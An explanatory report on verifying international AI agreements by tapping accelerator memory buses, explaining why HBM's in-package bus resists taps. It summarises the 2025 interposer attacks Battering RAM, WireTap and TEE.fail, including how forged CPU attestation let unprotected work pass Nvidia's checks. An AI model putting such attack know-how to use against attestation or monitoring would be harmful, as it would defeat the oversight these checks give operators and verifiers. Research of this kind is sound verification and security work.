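# Why the memory traffic of AI accelerators with HBM cannot be tapped from outside the package

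## What is an AI accelerator's memory bus, and why would an outside monitor read it?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's Tensor Processing Units. It stores a model's numbers in nearby memory chips and fetches them over a memory bus, the wires that carry commands, addresses and data between a processor and its memory. In many servers, the main processor's bus runs across a circuit board and through sockets, where someone can insert a device that copies the traffic. Most leading accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the accelerator die. The dies and the bus that connects them are sealed inside one package.

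The difference matters for arms control because states that agree to limit AI development would want to check what each other's accelerators compute. The numbers that cross the memory bus are nearly a direct record of that computation.

### How an accelerator uses its memory

An AI model consists mostly of weights, numbers that training adjusts. To run the model, the accelerator multiplies those weights by numbers that represent the input, and the results of one layer become the input of the next. A large model has too many weights to fit on the accelerator die. The H100, an NVIDIA accelerator, has 50 MB of shared on-die cache, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), while the older A100 has 80 GB of HBM. The accelerator therefore repeatedly copies some weights and intermediate results from memory into small, fast stores on the die, does the arithmetic, and writes back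 whatever it will need later but cannot keep on the die.

Both HBM and ordinary server memory are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each DRAM cell has a capacitor, which holds a bit as electrical charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the wiring. The cells are arranged in rows and columns, in blocks called banks. *Pudding* (2026), a paper on computing inside DRAM chips, describes the three commands of a read. First, the memory controller, a circuit on the processor's side, sends an "activate" command with a row address, and the chip senses the charge in that row. Next, a "read" command with a column address selects the part of the row that the processor wants, and the chip sends those bits out on the bus. Finally, a "precharge" command returns the bank to idle, ready for another row. Writes follow the same pattern, with the data flowing the other way.

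The bus has two groups of wires. *Terracotta* (2026), a proposal for a more flexible DRAM interface, distinguishes the command/address bus, over which the controller sends commands, from the data bus, which carries the stored values. On a standard server module, the data bus is typically 64 bits wide, and several DRAM chips respond in lockstep to fill it. Someone who recorded both groups would know what the processor read or wrote, at which address, and when. With a complete log of writes since power-on, they could also reconstruct the contents of every address the processor had written to. Recording only the command/address bus would reveal the pattern of accesses but not the values.

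Large language models use this bus heavily. They generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides the work into "prefill", when the accelerator processes all of the input at once, and "decode", when each step yields one new token. Decode needs both the weights and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every earlier token.

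In a worked example from *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each occupies 140 GB. The accelerator must read all of it to generate a single token, while transfers for the cache and other intermediate results come to less than 1.4 GB. At 2 TB per second the reading takes 70 milliseconds, so the whole model would cross the bus about fourteen times a second. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the arithmetic itself at half a millisecond. In practice, a model of that size would not fit in one accelerator's 80 GB of memory, so its operator would split it over several, and one pass over the weights can serve a batch of users. With long inputs, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the cache can match or exceed the weights in size, and the accelerator has to re-read it at every step.

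Accelerators use HBM because they move these volumes of data. Ma and Patterson give a bandwidth of 1,638 GB per second for one HBM4 stack, about 32 times the 51 GB per second they give for one module of DDR5, the current standard server memory.

Some intermediate results never cross the bus. FlashAttention, a method for computing the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, keeps its intermediate scores in on-die memory. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that this removes about 90% of that step's memory traffic. Even a perfect recording of the bus would therefore contain only the inputs and outputs of many calculations, and a monitor would have to recompute the intermediate steps to check them.

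### Taps, and the two meanings of "interposer"

A tap is a device attached to a link, or inserted into it, to copy the signals that pass through. On a server with socketed memory, a tap can be a thin circuit board that sits between the memory module and its socket, passes the signals on, and sends a copy elsewhere. The security literature calls such a board an "interposer".

Packaging engineers also use "interposer" for a slab or bridge of silicon inside the package, whose fine wires join the accelerator die to the HBM stacks. Both kinds of interposer sit between two parts and route connections from one to the other, which is why they share a name. But an attacker or inspector adds the board to read the traffic, whereas the silicon interposer is a working part of the product and the traffic cannot flow without it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)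 lists "HBM/interposer" among the connections that a monitor might try to tap, and there the term refers to the part inside the package. It is clearer to call the inserted board a "tap" and the slab a "silicon interposer".

### Two parties that do not trust each other's chips

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the policy research organisation RAND, borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, has to show that its computing complies with the rules. The verifier, which may be a government body or a third party, checks that it does. The prover declares what its accelerators did, including the models, data and code. For a data centre whose location is known, the verifier then has to establish that the work happened as declared and that the accelerators did no other large job.

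The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require parties to accept continuous on-site verification of how declared facilities use their chips. Possible methods include measuring power, heat and networking. If the methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the hardware off, so better monitoring would let permitted work continue. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four included verification by devices outside the chip.

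The verifier has reason to suspect the accelerators, since the prover or its allies may have designed, manufactured or altered them, and a compromised chip could produce false reports about its own work. The prover, in turn, has reason to suspect any equipment the verifier brings in, which could contain hidden functions for sabotage or for stealing model weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

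Baker and colleagues think security features inside the accelerator could in principle give the fullest view of a chip's activity, because they operate where the code and data are. But they doubt whether two rivals could rely on these features. Chip designers trade security against speed, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. If a flaw meant replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can sign statements about the code they run, need more research before they can serve this purpose on accelerators. It says they are currently better suited to limited tasks on one GPU than to verifying a full frontier training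 run.

### The case for a separate module

The alternative is to leave the computing to the accelerator and have a separate monitoring module, which both parties have vetted, observe it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) develop this idea in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their design pairs a small "Guarantee Processor", which collects measurements and checks them against agreed rules, with an enclosure that reveals or resists physical tampering.

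A module is attractive largely because it can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and it has less need for speed. Its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator maker's trade secrets. Both parties can then study the design, pick finished chips at random, scan them physically and compare the scans with the published plans. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the module could use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture and whose regular structure may make alterations easier to spot. Or it could contain several processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and compare results, so that a mismatch would reveal one corrupt chip.

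The parties also need to know much less about the accelerator. In the design Petrie and Aarne call an "interlock", all data and instructions enter the accelerator through the module, which can record the flow or stop it. Nobody then has to understand or trust the accelerator's internals, and the same module could be adapted to a new type of chip fairly quickly. It might even fit accelerators already in service, whereas Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer began work, to displace older accelerators in frontier development.

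The argument for the module is comparative. Baker and colleagues, who favour separate devices, admit that dedicated security hardware also has a poor record, but they expect its problems to be less severe than those of a full accelerator. Critics of this argument include Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), who in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* consider it difficult for two adversaries to establish trust in even a single component. They cite a survey that found no single inspection technique sufficient against a highly capable opponent. Such an opponent might plant a malicious circuit in a design bought from a third party, alter the chemical doping of transistors, or swap a die inside the package, and a software update could not fix any of these. Their own scheme avoids a jointly trusted processor by splitting the light in optical fibres, so that each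 side can check what the other's devices send. This works on a data centre's network links but does not transfer directly to a memory bus, which carries electrical signals over short wires.

### Why memory is the richest thing to read

A module could in principle measure memory, the instructions sent to the accelerator, network traffic, the chip's internal performance counters or its power supply. Petrie and Aarne single out memory as the source that shows the state of the workload itself, in enough detail to test claims about a model's architecture and to save snapshots for an auditor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar check, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared workload.

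Suppose a prover declares that a group of accelerators is being used only to answer users' questions with an approved model of 70 billion weights. With access to memory, the module could compare the 140 GB of weights with the approved version. It could also check the rest of the memory for a second model, or for gradients (corrections to the weights), which would point to training. With any other source of information, the verifier would have to infer some of this.

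A verifier reading memory traffic would also need to know how data moves between accelerators because, as Petrie and Aarne observe, each accelerator in a large job may look, on its own, as if it were doing standard matrix multiplications. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its HBM, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in a third of a second, so a module would have to sample the traffic or analyse it as it passed.

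The module could read the accelerator's memory through direct memory access (DMA), in which one device reads another's memory over a link between them. With DMA, however, the request is handled by the accelerator's own circuits, which the verifier distrusts. A tap on the memory bus would instead copy the signals that the accelerator must exchange with its DRAM to compute. The tap is appealing because falsifying those signals without spoiling the computation would be much harder than falsifying the reply to a DMA request.

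### A map of one server

A monitor might try to use a few of the connections in an AI server. The accelerator rates below are Petrie and Aarne's figures for the H100, except where the table names another device. The DDR5 figure is from Ma and Patterson.

| Part | Role in the server | Rate or size | Where its wiring runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with DDR memory | Runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators | 51 GB/s per DDR5 module | Across the motherboard, usually through sockets |
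| Accelerator with HBM | Does the model's arithmetic and holds its working data | About 3 TB/s | Inside the accelerator's package |
| PCIe | General-purpose link between the CPU, accelerators and cards | 128 GB/s | Across circuit boards and through slots |
| NVLink | NVIDIA's fast link between accelerators | 900 GB/s | Between packages, often by way of switches |
| Network card | Connects the server to others in the data centre | Up to 100 GB/s (ConnectX-8) | From the server to outside cables |
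| Power supply | Feeds the processors and memory | Up to 1,200 W per chip (B200) | Through cables and board-level power rails |

Actual machines are variations on this plan. In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, each compute tray holds two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, a CPU and two network cards. NVLink connects the trays to switches elsewhere in the rack, and a small management controller reports on the hardware over a separate network. The bus between accelerator and HBM is the fastest data connection in the table and the only one that runs entirely inside a package.

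## How is memory traffic captured on servers with socketed DDR memory?

The main processor (CPU) of an AI server usually keeps its data on removable memory modules. In 2025 researchers demonstrated three attacks that defeated the CPU's security features by putting a small board between a module and its socket, for about $1,000 or less. A verifier's monitor would connect at the same place, so the attacks give a fair idea of what a memory tap needs.

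### The module and its socket

A DDR module is a narrow circuit board that carries DRAM chips. Standard DDR4 and DDR5 server modules have 288 metal contacts along one edge, 0.85 mm apart, which press against springs in the socket. The modules are not soldered in place because owners need to replace faulty ones and add more. JEDEC, the standards body for the memory industry, publishes the function of every contact and the timing of every command so that one company's modules will work with another's processors. An outsider can use the same documents to decode recorded memory traffic.

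To attach a tap, someone removes the module, plugs the tap into the empty socket and plugs the module into the tap. The tap sends copies of the signals to a logic analyser, an instrument that records many digital signals at once. Server designers debug memory in much the same way.

The analyser has to keep up with the bus. A DDR5-4800 module has 64 data wires, each carrying 4.8 billion bits a second, so it can move 38.4 GB every second. Laboratory instruments can keep up with this rate, which is roughly one-eightieth of the rate at which an H100 exchanges data with its HBM. (The 51 GB per second that Ma and Patterson give for a DDR5 module is for a faster grade, with 6.4 billion transfers a second.)

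Such instruments used to be expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) recorded the unencrypted addresses that a protected program sent over the bus and inferred from them what the program was doing. Later researchers, citing that work, give a cost of around $170,000. Companies that relied on the CPU's protections could therefore argue that only a well-funded laboratory could get past them.

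### Three attacks on a small budget

All three attacks of 2025 targeted the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of server CPUs. Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A TEE signs a statement about its code, called an attestation, which remote users rely on to decide whether a machine is safe to use. Keysight, which makes test instruments, reviews the two attacks on DDR4 in *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe their own attack on DDR5 in *TEE.fail*.

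| Attack | Memory | What the board does | Cost | Speed of the bus | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Alters address signals (active) | Under $50 | No recording, so no analyser to keep up | Read and wrote memory that SGX protects; faked SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Copies traffic (passive) | About $1,000 | Slowed to 1,333 million transfers a second | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
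| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Copies traffic (passive) | Under $1,000 | Not given in the published summary | Extracted an attestation key that serves both SGX and TDX |

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is the cheapest because its board doesn't have to record anything. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* compares the board to a pair of simple switches controlled by a hobbyist's microcomputer. At chosen moments, the switches change the address signals so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cells. The attacker's software can then reach the protected program's encrypted data, which the CPU decrypts as if it were in its proper place.

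In 2024, the same Leuven group helped show, with an attack called BadRAM, that a CPU could be vulnerable to false information about its memory. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven attributes the new attack to the hardware architecture, which software cannot easily repair. The new board behaves normally until the server's startup checks for duplicate addresses have finished. This should concern a prover as much as a CPU maker, because a verifier's tap in the same position could change traffic as well as copy it.

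WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is closer to what a monitor would do. Its board copies the signals to a logic analyser without altering them. The analyser was about 25 years old, and the researchers bought it at an online auction for half of their total budget. It was too slow for DDR4's usual 1,600 to 3,200 million transfers a second, so they slowed the memory to 1,333 million, at which a module carries at most 10.7 GB per second. They then obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, which also lists higher bus speeds among the defences that the researchers propose.

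Kaspersky's review noted that nobody had yet done the same to DDR5, and attributed this to its higher speeds and different module design. TEE.fail, by an overlapping team, did it within weeks. Chuang and colleagues again used outdated analysers, which were not intended for DDR5. The team's summary gives no bus speed, so it doesn't show that such instruments can keep up with DDR5 at its full rate.

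The tap also captured only a small part of the server's memory traffic. A DDR5 module divides its data wires into two channels, and the Intel servers needed at least eight modules to enable SGX or TDX. The setup could observe one channel, so it missed at least fifteen others. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the observed channel. They also had to force those data out of the CPU's cache, because a request appears on the memory bus only when the cache cannot serve it, as Lee and colleagues had found years earlier. An attacker who runs the server can arrange all this, but a monitor can't count on it if it depends on the prover's operating system.

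### Why encryption did not stop the taps

CPU makers anticipated taps on the memory bus and added encryption to guard against them. According to *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for secure computing inside memory, Intel's Total Memory Encryption and AMD's Secure Memory Encryption encrypt all data that pass between processor and DRAM. The memory controller encrypts the data with AES-XTS before they leave the chip, so a tap on such a machine records only ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data.

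The method's weakness is that it is deterministic. The ciphertext is C = E(K, a, P), where K is a secret key, a is the address and P is the data. K stays the same while the machine runs, so if a program stores the same data at the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times.

An observer can use this repetition to build a dictionary that maps ciphertexts to the values they encrypt. A 128-bit AES block can take 2¹²⁸ values, far too many to list, but if a program stores only one of sixteen values at a particular address, sixteen entries are enough. An attacker who gets the CPU to encrypt known values at that address can look up later ciphertexts without learning K. Even without a dictionary, watching whether a ciphertext changes can reveal something about the data, as Wilke showed in a dissertation at the University of Lübeck.

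The version of SGX that Intel once built into personal computers used a stronger method. It mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time it was written. The CPU has to keep track of such a value for every block, which takes up memory and bandwidth. Chuang and colleagues say Intel adopted the weaker method because it wanted to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Keysight adds that server encryption has to keep pace with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic per second.

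Keysight concludes that "encryption without integrity is not protection", meaning that the CPU should also check whether anyone has tampered with the data. This would help against Battering RAM, which gets the CPU to accept ciphertext from the wrong place. It would do little against WireTap or TEE.fail, which tap the memory passively and change nothing that a check could detect. Defeating them requires encryption that doesn't produce the same ciphertext when the same data is written to the same address again.

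### The makers' replies

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, published the same day, says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Existing machines will probably stay vulnerable in any case. Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a change to the CPU's built-in low-level instructions) can alter the encryption engine, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

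The makers' position assumes that the data centre's operator keeps attackers out. The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, which comments on all three attacks). Customers who bought the technology to avoid having to trust their cloud provider have good reason to agree.

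Sakurai's remedy is a certificate that ties each CPU to the organisation that manages it, so that a user can refuse machines that might be in an attacker's hands. It could work well for a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but it is of little use for an arms-control agreement. There, the organisation that manages the machine is the prover, the one party with both a motive to tamper with it and all the time it needs.

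### False assurances about Nvidia accelerators

TEE.fail also undermined assurances about accelerators, without accessing an accelerator's memory. Nvidia's Confidential Computing lets a GPU produce its own attestation, but the user also has to know that the GPU belongs to the machine doing the work. Dstack, Phala Network's software for running programs inside TDX, relies on the CPU's attestation for this. Chuang and colleagues could forge that attestation with the key they had extracted through the CPU's DDR5 memory. They then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran programs with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's check.

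Tapping the weakest memory in the server did not expose the data in the GPU's HBM, but it was enough to deceive a remote user about which GPU was doing the work and whether anything protected it. A verifier who accepted signed reports from a prover's accelerators would face the same problem, because the reports might come from a few compliant machines in one room while the undeclared work ran in another.

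### What a permanent monitor would need

A cooperative monitor could connect at the same point, between the module and the socket, but its job is much harder than the attackers'. An attacker needs only one key, can start again if the server crashes, and can tolerate 45 minutes of slow memory. A monitor would have to run for years on a server in production use. Slowing DDR4 from 3,200 to 1,333 million transfers a second would cut the memory's peak bandwidth by 58%, which few operators would accept.

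The monitor would also have to cover every module. Chuang and colleagues used their control of the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto the channel they were watching, and a dishonest prover could use the same control to keep undeclared work off a monitored channel. Eight DDR5-4800 modules can together carry 307 GB per second, or about 26.5 million GB in a day at full load, so the monitor could keep only samples or short digital fingerprints of the traffic.

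Taps can also make memory less reliable. Any extra board lengthens the signal path and can weaken the signals, and Lee and colleagues counted keeping interference minimal among the main challenges for an attack. An attacker might tolerate an occasional memory error, but such errors across thousands of servers would give the prover a fair reason to remove the taps.

Unlike the researchers, the makers of a monitor could spend far more than $1,000 and design a proper product instead of using an old analyser and hand-soldered wires. Some commercial server modules, known as load-reduced modules, already carry buffer chips that receive the signals and resend them at full speed, so the basic electronics are familiar. The prover could also switch off memory encryption or share the key, so the verifier would not need to break the encryption. A permanent tap on DDR memory therefore looks feasible,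 though none of the 2025 attacks tested one.

### The conditions that made tapping possible

The attacks depended on several features of socketed memory, most of which HBM lacks because its bus never leaves the package:

- **A removable part.** The researchers could open the connection between processor and memory, insert a board and close it again without damaging either side.
- **Large contacts.** With 288 contacts at a spacing of 0.85 mm, Chuang and colleagues could build their tap with tweezers and simple soldering irons.
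- **Electrical tolerance.** DDR signals already cross several centimetres of circuit board and a connector, so they can survive a short detour.
- **A public standard.** Anyone can find out what each contact does and how to interpret the commands.
- **A manageable speed.** One DDR5-4800 module carries at most 38.4 GB per second, and the WireTap team could slow its DDR4 memory further.
- **Separate channels.** An instrument can record one channel while the rest of the memory works normally.
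- **Intelligible traffic.** The addresses cross the bus unencrypted, and the encryption of the data repeats itself enough for an observer to learn from it.

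## What stops the same kind of tap on HBM?

HBM shares some of the features that made DDR memory easy to tap. Its standard is public, its channels work independently, and on NVIDIA's H100 the data cross the bus unencrypted. Anyone who could connect to the wires would have a good chance of understanding the signals. But the wires are hard to reach because they run between pieces of silicon inside a finished package and never leave it.

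The details of HBM vary between generations, but the basic layout is the same from HBM2E to HBM4. Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, a 2021 technical brief, covers the structure most fully. The H100 uses the next generation, HBM3, and the later H200 uses a faster version called HBM3E. JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, and the three large memory makers planned to start production in 2026.

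### The path of one read

The package is built in layers. Solder balls join the circuit board to an organic substrate, which works like a small, dense circuit board. The silicon interposer lies on the substrate. The accelerator die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on the interposer, connected to it by microbumps. Each stack has a base die with four or eight DRAM dies above it in HBM2E and up to sixteen in HBM4.

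Suppose the accelerator needs 32 bytes of a model's weights that are not in its on-die cache. In HBM2E, the read uses the same three commands as in other DRAM and goes as follows:

1. The memory controller on the accelerator die converts the address into a channel, bank, row and column. It then issues an "activate" command with the bank and row.
2. The command leaves the accelerator die through microbumps, crosses the silicon interposer along fine parallel traces, and enters the base die through a matching set of microbumps.
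3. The base die passes the command upwards through "through-silicon vias", vertical metal connections that run through the dies themselves. Each layer of the stack has about 5,000 of them, including those for power. The DRAM die that serves the channel opens the row.
4. The controller sends a "read" command with the column address by the same route.
5. After a fixed delay, the DRAM die sends back 256 bits, which is 32 bytes. They travel down the vias, through the base die and across the interposer to the accelerator die, over 64 data wires in four successive transfers. A timing signal, the strobe, runs beside them so that the controller knows when to read each bit.
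6. A "precharge" command closes the row.

At full speed, the four transfers take two clock cycles, or 1.25 nanoseconds. Reading the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model once would take about 4.4 billion of these four-transfer reads. The commands and data never travel over the circuit board.

### No socket and no board trace

According to Micron, all of the memory traffic stays inside the package. The command, address and data wires end at the accelerator die. Power and ground lines do leave the package, running from the stack through the interposer and the substrate to the solder balls underneath. A few test signals can leave too, because the HBM standard defines a separate port for the memory maker to examine its product after assembly.

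A device placed between the package and the board could therefore reach the power supply and the accelerator's other links, such as PCIe and NVLink, but no part of the memory data bus. An inspector can unplug the accelerator from its server, but this does not expose the bus, because all of it is inside the package.

Manufacturers put the HBM bus inside the package for bandwidth, not to keep anyone out. Micron estimates that the best circuit boards can route only about 384 memory data lines to one chip. A single HBM2E stack has 1,024, and a typical package holds four to six stacks, for a total of 4,096 to 6,144 lines. Graphics memory, which sits on the board, compensates for its narrower bus by running each wire much faster, which takes a good deal of power. HBM uses many more wires at lower speeds, and only silicon can carry so many in so little space. Moving the bus onto the board, where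 a monitor could reach it, would sacrifice much of HBM's bandwidth.

### Thousands of contacts, a hair's breadth apart

If someone did get inside the package, the next obstacle would be how small and closely spaced the contacts are. A DDR5 module has 288 contacts, spaced 0.85 mm apart. Shilov (2023), in *HBM4 in Development, Organizers Eyeing Even Wider 2048-Bit Interface*, gives around 3,982 for an HBM3 stack, spaced 55 micrometres apart. The DDR5 spacing is about 15 times as wide. Micron's HBM2E stack has 6,303 microbumps at about the same spacing as HBM3, on an underside no larger than 11 by 10 mm. A wire only 0.1 mm thick would short-circuit neighbouring microbumps.

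A tap would not need every bump, because many carry power or ground. The 2015 version of JEDEC's standard, *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM*, assigns 212 bumps to each of a stack's eight channels. Of these, 128 carry data, 14 carry commands and addresses, and the rest serve timing, error checking, spare connections and similar functions. A monitor could record the pattern of accesses on one channel using only the 14 command and address wires and a few for timing. To recover the contents, it would also need the data wires and some of the others.

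A tap could not leave out the 16 wires for "data bus inversion". To save power, the sender compares each new byte with the previous one on the same wires. If more than four of the eight bits would change, it sends the opposite of every bit and signals this on an extra wire. Without that wire, a recording would contain many bytes with every bit wrong. The rule is public, so it is no defence against a tap, but it adds to the number of connections the tap needs.

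Published figures for the contact spacing of HBM4 differ. Shilov reported in 2023 that it would have to fall "well below" 55 micrometres. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives about 10 micrometres, down from a historical 40. Shilov's figure fits the geometry better. The planners wanted to double the density of connections without enlarging the stack. Doubling the density of a 55-micrometre grid requires a spacing of about 39 micrometres (55 divided by the square root of two), whereas a spacing of 10 micrometres would increase it thirtyfold. The 10-micrometre figure also comes from a discussion of how to bond the DRAM dies to one another, so it may not apply to the bumps under the base die. With either spacing, the contacts would be harder to reach than those of HBM3.

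### Fifty times the traffic of a DDR5 module

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second, according to the JEDEC announcement in StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025). Together, the wires carry up to 2,048 GB per second (2,048 × 8 gigabits, divided by 8 bits per byte). The table below compares this with earlier generations of HBM and with the DDR5-4800 modules of the previous section. The HBM2E figures come from Micron, and the HBM3E figures from Siemens' *HBM3e and HBM4*, a guide for chip designers.

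| | DDR5-4800 module | HBM2E stack | HBM3E stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data wires | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Speed of each wire | 4.8 Gb/s | 3.2 Gb/s | 9.2 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |
| Independent channels | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Peak bandwidth | 38.4 GB/s | 410 GB/s | About 1,180 GB/s | About 2,050 GB/s |
| Compared with DDR5-4800 | 1 | 11 times | 31 times | 53 times |

The HBM4 column shows what the standard specifies, and makers intend to exceed it. Siemens cites up to 3.3 TB per second for the most advanced versions. An accelerator with six stacks at the standard rate could move about 12 TB per second.

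A monitor could reduce the load by watching only part of the bus. One HBM4 channel has 64 data wires, as many as a DDR5 module, and carries at most 64 GB per second. That is less than twice the traffic of a DDR5-4800 module, so a well-designed recorder could probably keep up. But it would capture only one thirty-second of the stack's bandwidth, and as with DDR memory, a prover could keep undeclared work on the other channels. A recorder covering several channels would also have to follow the clock of each one, because JEDEC does not require the channels to be synchronized.

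The speed and width of HBM therefore make a tap expensive and more likely to sample the traffic than record all of it. They would not rule out a tap if there were somewhere to attach it.

### Wires with little to spare

A tap also disturbs the signal it copies. Each wire behaves partly like a capacitor, which the sending circuit must charge or discharge whenever the bit changes. If the sender has a resistance R and the wire and receiver have a combined capacitance C, the voltage takes about 2.2 × R × C to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of its final value. Any probe adds capacitance to C, which slows every change.

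As an illustration, if a sender has a resistance of 50 ohms and a probe has a capacitance of half a picofarad, the probe lengthens the signal's rise time by 55 picoseconds. When the WireTap researchers slowed their DDR4 memory to 1,333 million transfers a second, each bit lasted 750 picoseconds, so an extra 55 picoseconds would have mattered little. At HBM4's 8 gigabits per second, a bit lasts 125 picoseconds, and the same increase would take up almost half of that time.

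Reflections are another problem. Fast memory on a circuit board usually has resistors at the receiving end that absorb the signal, so it does not bounce back along the wire and blur the bits behind it. HBM omits these resistors to save power, and JEDEC's 2015 standard specifies unterminated wires for data, addresses, commands and clocks. Micron explains that the signal weakens enough along the interposer's thin traces to make the resistors unnecessary. This works for a plain connection from one die to another, but a probe would add a side branch that could reflect part of the signal, and nothing at the end of the wire would absorb the echo.

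Siemens also warns that HBM4 tolerates smaller timing errors than HBM3E, and that its more closely packed wires are more prone to reflections and to interference from one another. Even without a tap, designers have to simulate the dies, interposer and package together to get a clean signal.

HBM2E's sending circuits have a programmable strength, which might compensate for a small extra load. The memory can also run slowly. Micron specifies a clock range from 50 MHz up to the maximum, which is 1.6 GHz in its example. At 50 MHz, each bit would last 32 times as long as at 1.6 GHz, so a laboratory with access to the wires could slow the bus until its instruments could keep up, as WireTap did. The stack's bandwidth would fall from 410 to about 13 GB per second, so this could work only for a short experiment.

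### An assembly that does not come apart

To insert a tap between the stack and the interposer, someone would have to detach the stack, fit the tap and solder everything back together. Micron describes how manufacturers fix a faulty joint on an ordinary circuit board by removing the component, cleaning the surface and attaching a replacement. They cannot do this on a silicon interposer. If one microbump failed and the memory could not repair the fault internally, the manufacturer would have to scrap the accelerator die and all of its HBM stacks.

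Because that is so costly, HBM includes spare connections. Micron's product has one for each data byte, or one for every two bytes if the inversion feature has to keep working. When a wire fails, the accelerator and the stack can both shift its signal to the neighbouring wire, that wire's signal to the next, and so on until the last signal reaches the spare. This can rescue a package with a few bad joints, but it would not help an inspector who had detached the whole stack, because all the joints would be open at once.

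Vertical space is scarce too. Micron makes its stack the same height as the accelerator die so that one flat cooler can cover both. Even a very thin board under the stack would lift it above the die and spoil the contact with the cooler. Small differences in height matter to memory makers. According to Semiconductor Engineering's article on HBM4, JEDEC raised the maximum stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, and the extra 55 micrometres were enough to let makers build sixteen layers with microbumps instead of adopting a new bonding process.

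In a security study of NVIDIA's accelerators, Gu, Valdez and colleagues judge that trying to open such a package and probe inside it would probably destroy the silicon. A verifier could not take that risk, because the accelerator must still work afterward.

### Socionext's experience

Chipmakers also want to reach these wires, because they need to know whether the connections work before they sell the product. They have the design files, specialised equipment and full control over the parts. The Japanese company Socionext faced this problem when it developed a processor with four HBM stacks for AI and scientific computing. Synopsys, the chip-design software company that supplied the test circuits, describes the case in *Ensuring Testability of an Ultra Large Scale HBM-Based Multi-Die SoC* (2024).

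Each stack had about 1,700 signal connections to the main die, or 6,800 across the four stacks. This is close to the count in the JEDEC standard, which has eight channels with 212 bumps each (1,696) plus 20 shared signals for functions such as reset, temperature and testing, for a total of 1,716.

Socionext had two chances to test the connections, before and after assembly. Before assembly, the main die was still part of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once. Chipmakers normally test dies at this stage by pressing fine needles onto their contacts, but the 1,700 bumps of each memory interface were too numerous and too close together for this. After assembly, the connections were complete but lay inside the package, where the needles could not reach them.

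Socionext's engineers solved the problem with circuits on the die that tested the connections and reported the results through a few accessible test pins. The circuits also let them repair faulty connections. The product shipped on schedule, with its memory running at 3.6 gigabits per second on each wire. This worked for Socionext because it trusted its own circuits, but a verifier would be relying on a report from the chip under suspicion.

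Synopsys sells the test circuits and has an interest in making the older method look hopeless, but its account agrees with the dimensions in the standard. Memory makers also seem to avoid probing the microbumps. Micron notes that the bump pattern under its stack has gaps where a memory maker may put separate pads for test probes. Once the stack is in place, those pads face the interposer and are as inaccessible as the bumps.

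Socionext's package also had too few solder balls to bring the memory bus outside. It measured 65 by 65 mm and had 4,040 balls for all its connections to the board, including power, while the memory interfaces alone would have needed 6,800.

### What accelerator makers assume about HBM

Companies that sell secure computing on accelerators rely on the same physical barrier. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the accelerator, so a tap on that link would record only ciphertext. In its introduction to the feature on the H100, NVIDIA says that it does not encrypt the HBM inside the package, which it describes as "considered secure against everyday physical attack tools".

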